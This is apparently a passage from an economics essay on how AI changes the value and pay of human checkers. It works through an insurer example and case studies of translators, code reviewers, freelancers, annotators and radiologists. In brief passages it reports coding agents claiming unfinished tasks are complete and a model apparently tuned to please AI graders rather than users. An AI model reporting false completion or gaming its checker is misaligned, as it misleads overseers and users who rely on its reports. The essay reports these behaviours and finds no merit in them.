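Here e is the share of items that contain an error, L is the loss from each missed error, and d and u are the shares of errors that skilled and unskilled checkers catch. Suppose 5% of the insurer's drafts are wrong, each missed error costs $400, and skilled handlers catch 90% of errors while unskilled ones catch 60%. Skill is then worth 0.05 × $400 × 0.30, or $6 a claim. If AI improves so that only 0.5% of drafts are wrong, skill is worth 60 cents a claim.

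The next table shows what the insurer gains per claim after paying the handler, at the wages in the earlier example.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Skilled checker ($5 a claim) | Unskilled checker ($2 a claim) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$13.00 | +$10.00 | Skilled |
| 1.5% | +$0.40 | +$1.60 | Unskilled |
| 0.5% | −$3.20 | −$0.80 | No checker |

The insurer should use skilled checkers when more than 2.5% of drafts are wrong, unskilled checkers when between about 0.8% and 2.5% are wrong, and no checkers below that. As its AI improves, the same office could therefore move from well-paid experts to Babbage's cheap labour, and then to something like Bright's fully automatic machine. Two theories that seem to contradict each other may each be right at different error rates.

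AI error rates vary a lot between kinds of work. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly solved 98% of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. How hard people find a task is therefore a poor guide to how often AI gets it wrong.

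The calculation also assumes that AI keeps doing the same work, but firms are likely to give more important work to more reliable systems. At an error rate of 0.5%, skill is worth $6 an item again if each missed error costs $4,000, and $60 if it costs $40,000. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluator METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. As models improve, firms may also give them longer tasks, which leave more room for mistakes and take longer to check. Suppose an engineering design takes four hours to check, 4% of designs contain an error, and each missed error costs $20,000. At the same detection rates, skill is worth $240 a design, twice the $120 of extra wages.

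The gap between skilled and unskilled checkers may change too. If the remaining errors are subtle, skilled checkers might catch 60% of them and unskilled checkers only 10%, so skill would be worth more for each error. If neither group can see the errors, skill would not help catch them.

False alarms matter more as errors become rare. Suppose an unskilled checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound drafts. If five drafts in a thousand contain errors, the checker catches three of them and also rejects about 20 sound drafts. A skilled checker who wrongly rejects only 1% would raise about 10 fewer false alarms. If each false alarm costs $30 to sort out, this adds about 30 cents per draft to the value of skill.

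### Will people who can verify become scarce?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to verify it will become the limit on economic growth. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show up. They sort work into four kinds by comparing the two costs.

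| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products produced chat messages, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. They expect more work to enter the runaway risk zone as AI takes on longer tasks. They also want to replace the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks with one based on whether anyone can measure the results. By their account, pay would fall in difficult jobs with measurable results, however much education those jobs require. It would rise for people whose work has no good measure, or who accept liability for what AI produces.

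In this account, demand for verification grows while the supply of people who can do it shrinks. Firms automate the junior work through which people become experts, which resembles Ide's argument about tacit knowledge. Experienced professionals also turn what they know into training data because each of them gains by doing so, which Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse. Braverman thought managers would have to extract this knowledge, but here the experts hand it over voluntarily.

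The argument is stronger on why society might need more verification than on why employers would pay for it. Suppose the insurer's customers bear $300 of the $400 loss from each error. With 5% of drafts wrong, a skilled checker now saves the insurer $4.50 a claim and costs $5, while an unskilled one saves $3 and costs $2. The insurer will use the unskilled checker, although the skilled one would be better for the insurer and its customers combined. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of problem and want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm. If they are right, checkers' pay will depend on the law as well as on their skill.

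AI could also increase the supply of verification by checking other AI systems' work. An AI checker may cost only a few cents an item, so it doesn't have to match a skilled person to be worth using. Suppose 5% of the drafts are wrong and a second AI system catches 90% of the errors. Then 0.5% of decisions are still wrong, and human skill is again worth 60 cents a claim. Catalini and colleagues reply that the two systems will tend to miss the same errors. If the second system catches none of the errors in half the cases and 90% in the other half, 2.75% of decisions are still wrong. Human skill is then worth $3.30 a claim, assuming people catch the same shares of these errors as before.

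The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the blind spots overlap. Firms can reduce the overlap by using models from different developers, or by using checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as running a program to see whether it works. But a system can also become good at satisfying its checker. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but if it is right, a second AI system might miss errors that matter to the user.

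### How well do models judge work?

Research proposals are an extreme test of judgement, because nobody can look up which one is better. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one at least two points above the other.

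The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's choice 60% of the time. The others did not do clearly better than guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with the choice 77% of the time. General ability did not seem to help much, since Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance.

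The human figure of 77% is less impressive than it looks. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because a person had a strong and confident preference, and this selection probably favours people over models. The researchers also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

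There is no independent right answer, so a model that disagrees with the researchers isn't necessarily showing worse judgement. But some of the models' failures were clearly mistakes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were told not to. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort and 60% at its highest.

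Models do much better when an experiment's results can settle who was right. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, paid each to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard, which the best model beat. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

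These results fit Catalini and colleagues' distinction better than the routine-task model's, since designing an experiment was never a routine task. They suggest that AI will take over checking sooner where it eventually becomes clear who was right. The insurer's claims probably fit that description better than the research proposals do, because appeals or audits reveal many wrong decisions.

An AI checker also has to reject bad work. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses with models' ratings and found that the models rarely rejected a hypothesis. The models agreed with the scientists more often when they had to pick the better of two hypotheses, because they could no longer call it a tie. The main comparison used models from 2025, so newer ones may be stricter. An insurer that asks its AI checker whether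 each draft is acceptable could still get too many approvals, and asking it to choose between two drafts would work better.

### What would tell the theories apart?

Braverman, Bright and the expertise model can all predict lower pay for checkers, so finding it would not show which theory is right.

| Observation | Theory it would support |
|---|---|
| Many low-paid checkers and a few well-paid ones, mainly in firms that divide the work | Babbage and Braverman |
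| Training times fall wherever AI corrects itself, however managers arrange the work | Bright |
| Graduate checkers' pay rises relative to that of equally experienced non-graduates | Skill-biased technical change |
| Checks that follow rules disappear, while people keep the checks that need judgement | Routine-task model |
| Checkers' pay and numbers move in opposite directions | Expertise model |
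| People catch fewer errors the longer they have done nothing but check | Bainbridge |
| Pay rises most where checkers or their firms are liable for mistakes | Catalini and colleagues |

Autor, Levy and Murnane compared two departments of Cabot Bank. A similar comparison of firms that use the same AI would help to distinguish Braverman's explanation from Bright's. Under the expertise model, if pay falls because the work has become easier to enter, the number of checkers should rise. If pay and numbers both fall, employers probably need less checking.

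Pay and employment data can't show whether checking work requires the skill of producing it. Researchers could find out by planting errors in AI output and giving it to people who used to do the work themselves and to people who have only ever checked it. If both groups catch the same errors, checkers don't need the skill of producing the work. If the former producers catch more at first but lose their lead over the next few years, Bainbridge was right that checkers need that skill and that it fades without practice.

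Such a study would also have to record how often the AI makes mistakes and how much they cost. In the insurer's case, the value of skill falls from $6 to 60 cents a claim when errors become rarer, even though a skilled handler's advantage in catching them stays the same. A researcher who saw only the falling wage might conclude that checking had become easier.

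## What has happened in work that has moved from producing to checking?

Firms have already moved a good deal of work from producing to checking, and the resulting jobs vary widely. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of more than twenty companies, found that professional and technical workers increasingly supervised generative AI instead of doing tasks themselves. It compares them with two groups who already supervise machines: nuclear plant operators, who have interesting, well-paid jobs, and people who mind factory equipment, who often earn less. AI could create both kinds of job, since reading through routine output is tedious but working out why a result looks wrong takes skill.

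### Translators who correct machines

Well before ChatGPT, translation agencies were paying freelancers to correct machine drafts, a task called post-editing. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, cites industry data indicating that post-editing had become the dominant method by 2020.

Surveys of translators suggest a slower change. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) found that more translators agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting towards post-editing. But it also cites a British survey in which post-editing made up 23.5% of respondents' work on average, and a French one from 2022 in which 57% refused to do any. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) mentions interviews with experts at the expensive end of the market,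 who used far less machine translation than the interviewers had expected. Post-editing therefore seems central to agencies' business, but many established translators still mostly translate.

Agencies usually price post-editing as a discount on full translation. For *Lost in compensation* (2025), Girletti and Lefer surveyed 370 freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland. Belgian agencies paid them an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, about 40% less.

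Suppose a translator produces 500 words an hour at 8 cents a word, earning $40 an hour. A post-editor paid 60% of that rate, or 4.8 cents a word, must edit 833 words an hour to earn the same. A post-editor who edits 600 words an hour works 20% faster than the translator but earns $28.80.

A translator who gives a 40% discount for post-editing has to work about 67% faster to earn the same per hour. Terribile analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists translated or revised for one agency between 2019 and mid-2021, and found that post-editing was 66% faster on average. The average post-editor would therefore earn almost the same per hour, but the gain in speed varied greatly between languages. The table applies Terribile's figures to the translator in the example.

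| | Change in speed | Words an hour | Earnings an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | +130% | 1,150 | $55.20 |
| All eleven language pairs | +66% | 830 | $39.84 |
| English to Swedish | −7% | 465 | $22.32 |

These speeds probably overstate the benefit of post-editing. The agency tended to choose well-structured, repetitive texts for it, which would have been quicker to translate anyway. The software also stopped timing after two minutes without activity, so it left out longer spells of research. Suppose translating 500 words from scratch takes an hour of typing and 15 minutes of research, and post-editing makes the typing 66% faster but requires the same research. The translator then earns $32 an hour and the post-editor about $28.

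Some agencies pay post-editors by the number of characters they change. Terribile found that this measure did not correlate strongly with the time the work took. This makes sense, because a post-editor can spend several minutes confirming that a sentence is right, change nothing, and earn nothing for that time.

A second linguist revised every text at this agency, and the revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on human translations. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better or easier, or that some revisers checked them less carefully. The data can't show which, and they predate large language models, which may since have made post-editing faster.

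Not all freelancers give the 40% discount. In a 2025 survey of 212 freelancers by the agency GTS Translation, about half gave no discount for post-editing, and most of the others gave 10 to 30%. Swiss freelancers who post-edited directly for clients usually charged by the hour, at an average of 94 francs, slightly more than they charged for revising translations. With an hourly fee, the client pays for the extra time a bad draft takes. In Belgium, where most post-editing came through agencies that paid by the word, 38% of freelancers were satisfied with their income from all their language work, compared with 60% in Switzerland. Other differences between the two markets could also explain that gap.

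Post-editors may also be doing harder work than their pay reflects. In Ara Balears' *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession*, a translator who works for Swiss clients says that easy texts now go straight to machines and only the difficult ones reach people. In a survey of 381 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, a British professional body, only a quarter felt that their pay was fair for their experience, according to ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026). The full results, in *translators work related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025), show that people who did more post-editing felt they had less control at work and thought their pay less fair. Translators with less bargaining power may have to accept more post-editing, so this doesn't prove that post-editing caused the dissatisfaction.

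The number of people doing this work has also fallen. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators' share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak. In Bowker and Rodrigues' Quebec survey, 29% of those who answered were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Of the 48 translators in a position to supervise students on work placements, 13 were no longer willing to do so and ten were less willing than before, which could leave fewer people able to check translations later.

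If post-editing paid less because it was easier to enter, the expertise model would predict more translators, not fewer. Babbage's division of labour doesn't fit well either, because the same people usually post-edit and translate from scratch. At Terribile's agency, 92% of post-editors did both. Post-editing fits better as a validation role, which needs the old skill but takes less time per item. Pay then depends on whether enough extra work arrives to fill the hours saved, and in translation it apparently hasn't. Post-editors' lack of control also fits the narrower version of the deskilling thesis, in which workers lose discretion over jobs that still require a lot of knowledge.

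### Programmers who review code

Software firms were checking code long before AI wrote it. In code review, another programmer reads each change before it becomes part of the shared program. *The End of Code Review* (2026) estimates that review takes up 10 to 15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. Reviewers are often the most experienced people on a project. They are usually salaried, so checking has no separate price, unlike in translation.

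AI assistants increased the load on the people who review code. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after the release of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Core contributors reviewed about 6.5% more code but wrote about 19% less of their own, while the gains in output came mostly from less experienced contributors. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and so has a commercial interest in the subject, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use completed 98% more code changes and that reviews took 91% longer. Teams that were already busy may have adopted more AI, but both sets of figures suggest that writing sped up more than checking did.

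Since then, programmers have begun to hand whole tasks to AI agents, which can edit many files before anyone reviews the changes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about their experience with agents. Of those surveyed, 83% said agents had reduced their workload and 72% said agents had reduced their mental effort. Yet 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 58% said the same about keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents. About four in ten said agents often reported that a task was complete when parts were missing or broken.

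These answers are compatible if agents remove many hours of fairly easy work and leave fewer hours of harder work, as the expertise model predicts for senior engineers. But the model also predicts higher pay, which the survey didn't measure. And 65% of the developers had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain, so some of the time saved may be lost later, when someone has to change the code again.

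Firms are also handing code review to AI. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) collected 54,713 review comments that three AI agents had left in 341 software projects. *The End of Code Review* argues that human review is now redundant. It says that when agents write code and a person must approve it, the person becomes a bottleneck and the approval gives only an appearance of safety. It concludes that, for routine changes, the drawbacks of compulsory human inspection already outweigh the benefits.

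The argument about routine changes is persuasive, because tests catch many of their faults and a missed one is usually cheap to fix. It is weaker for changes to a payment system or a hospital's records, where a single missed error could cost more than employing reviewers for years. An agent that reports unfinished work as finished also weakens the case for removing the reviewer, although a separate agent might catch the false report. So far, software fits Catalini and colleagues' prediction that checking would become the bottleneck. If reviewers lose that work, it would support Bright's prediction that the machine would eventually inspect its own output, which seems to have begun for small changes.

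### Freelancers who repair AI drafts

Changes in demand show up quickly on freelance websites because clients can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to jobs that depend more on manual skills. Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling with Generative AI*, cite a study of Upwork in which writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and earnings by 5.2%. The two results measure different things, since postings can fall sharply while the freelancers who remain lose only a few jobs each.

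*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) reports research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou in which top-rated freelancers fared no better than others and may have fared worse. If a good reputation indicates skill, this is evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps skilled workers.

Rajpal argues that the remaining work is changing in a way that deskills freelancers. Clients now produce a first draft with AI, notice that it sounds artificial or contains errors, and hire a freelancer to fix it for less than they once paid for original work. A salaried employee might still get training, but freelancers mostly learn through paid jobs, so a writer who spends the week correcting AI drafts gets less practice at writing. As AI improves, clients will need fewer corrections, and by then freelancers may have lost their old skills without learning new ones.

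Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the change in freelance work is thin. Rajpal attributes it to an interview study that is still in preparation, and doesn't say how many people were interviewed, how they were chosen or what they earned. Rajpal also co-authored a finished study, by Imteyaz and colleagues, that surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 about how they learn. The freelancers had come to choose skills that would win work soon over skills that would develop their careers, and they used AI to plan their learning. The study did not test anyone's skill or compare people who write with people who correct drafts. Experiments in other settings suggest that relying on AI can reduce learning but that asking it for explanations can preserve learning, so people may still learn something from correcting drafts.

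Rajpal also treats translation as having completed the same change, though it has done so only in part. To support the claim that post-editing had become central, the paper cites the same research by Nitzke and colleagues that Lesznyák describes as finding much less post-editing than expected.

The claim about pay has better support. In experiments by Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), which Rajpal cites, people chose to pay workers less for work of the same quality if the workers had used AI. They thought these workers had put in less effort and less of themselves. Rajpal expects the penalty to be largest for someone who only corrects a machine's draft. That goes beyond the experiments, which were about workers who used AI to do a job. A client who hires an editor because the AI's draft was unusable already knows the machine wasn't enough, and might value the editor more.

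The task and expertise models do not predict a penalty for seeming to make little effort. Such a penalty is closer to Joan Woodward's view that firms underpaid chemical plant operators because the firms didn't recognise mental work as skill. The fall in both jobs and earnings looks more like the result of weaker demand than of easier entry. Braverman's prediction that workers would lose their knowledge has not yet been properly tested among freelancers.

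### People who grade AI for its developers

AI companies employ another group of checkers, often called annotators, to improve their models. Annotators label examples, choose the better of two answers or write what a good answer would contain. Developers use these judgements to train or test the models.

Early work of this kind was often very badly paid. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. More recently, companies have wanted specialists. *Business Insider* reported in September 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had dismissed about 500 general annotators, roughly a third of the team, and planned to increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold. In October 2025 Mercor, which recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to train AI, said it had more than 30,000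 contractors and paid them over $85 an hour on average.

These figures come from press reports and a company's own data, and no official statistics cover the occupation. The gap between $2 and $85 also exaggerates any change in what the work demands, because the first is a wage in Nairobi and the second is mostly for people whose other jobs pay well. But it makes sense that the work would come to demand more skill. Almost anyone could pick the better answer when models wrote clumsy English, but only a lawyer may be able to spot the errors in fluent legal advice. Skilled checkers then have a larger advantage over unskilled ones, so their skill is worth more to the developer.

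The jobs became more demanding mainly because companies dismissed general annotators and hired specialists such as physicians. This is a composition effect, like the one in the machine shop that replaced craftsmen with operators and engineers.

Specialists may not keep the work for long either. *Wired* reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors who graded Google's AI products had lost their jobs. Many had master's degrees or doctorates. Some earned $28 to $32 an hour, while others earned $18 to $22 for the same work through a different contractor. Workers feared their ratings were training a system to rate automatically. That would be an example of the Codifier's Curse, in which experts sell the knowledge that makes them scarce. Experts can still be worth hiring for questions the model hasn't mastered, but those questions keep changing, so a contract can end as soon as the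 model improves in one subject.

### Radiologists, who have kept the job

Radiologists interpret medical images, a task that AI learned early. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon do better. But Deena Mousa (2025) reports in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American radiologists earned $520,000 on average in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, and that hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places.

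Software can now spare radiologists much of their reading. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women there, AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read every mammogram, and a second read only those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this reduced the number of readings by 44% and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system.

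Checking AI is difficult even for radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
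|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, although even the most experienced got more than half of those images wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, so an employer who looked only at those cases might conclude that novices could do the work. The experiment supports the prediction that catching plausible errors takes the skill of producing the work, but it also shows that people who have the skill don't always use it.

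Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that showing radiologists an AI system's predictions did not make their diagnoses more accurate on average, even though the system was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's evidence and treated it as if it were independent of their own. Bainbridge described a similar difficulty, in which a firm asks people to judge a machine that it bought because the machine judges better than they do.

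Accuracy alone therefore can't explain why radiologists have kept their position. The law in most places requires a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and Mousa reports that malpractice insurers may refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. These rules can change. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit got European approval for software that reports on some healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. For now, though, hospitals can't replace radiologists with cheaper checkers, whereas translation agencies can lower the rates they pay.

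Radiologists' pay fits Catalini and colleagues' prediction that pay would hold up where someone is liable for mistakes. But it also holds up because doctors order more scans each year and limited training places restrict how many people can compete for the work. Validation is also only part of the job. Mousa cites an older study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as advising other doctors and supervising scans. Their pay is therefore better evidence that licensed experts can prosper alongside AI than that checking AI is itself well paid.

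### What European law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends a weaker form of this protection to other work that uses "high-risk" AI, including many systems for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Developers must design the systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

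The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Most post-editors, code reviewers and freelance editors fall outside these rules. Where the rules apply, they could raise demand for skilled checkers, as Catalini and colleagues would expect, because an employer could no longer give the job to whoever is cheapest. How much they raise it depends on what counts as "necessary competence". A radiologist's licence takes years to earn, but the Act sets no minimum qualification for most overseers, so an employer might try to comply with a short course. The Act also doesn't require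 employers to test overseers by planting errors and counting how many they catch.
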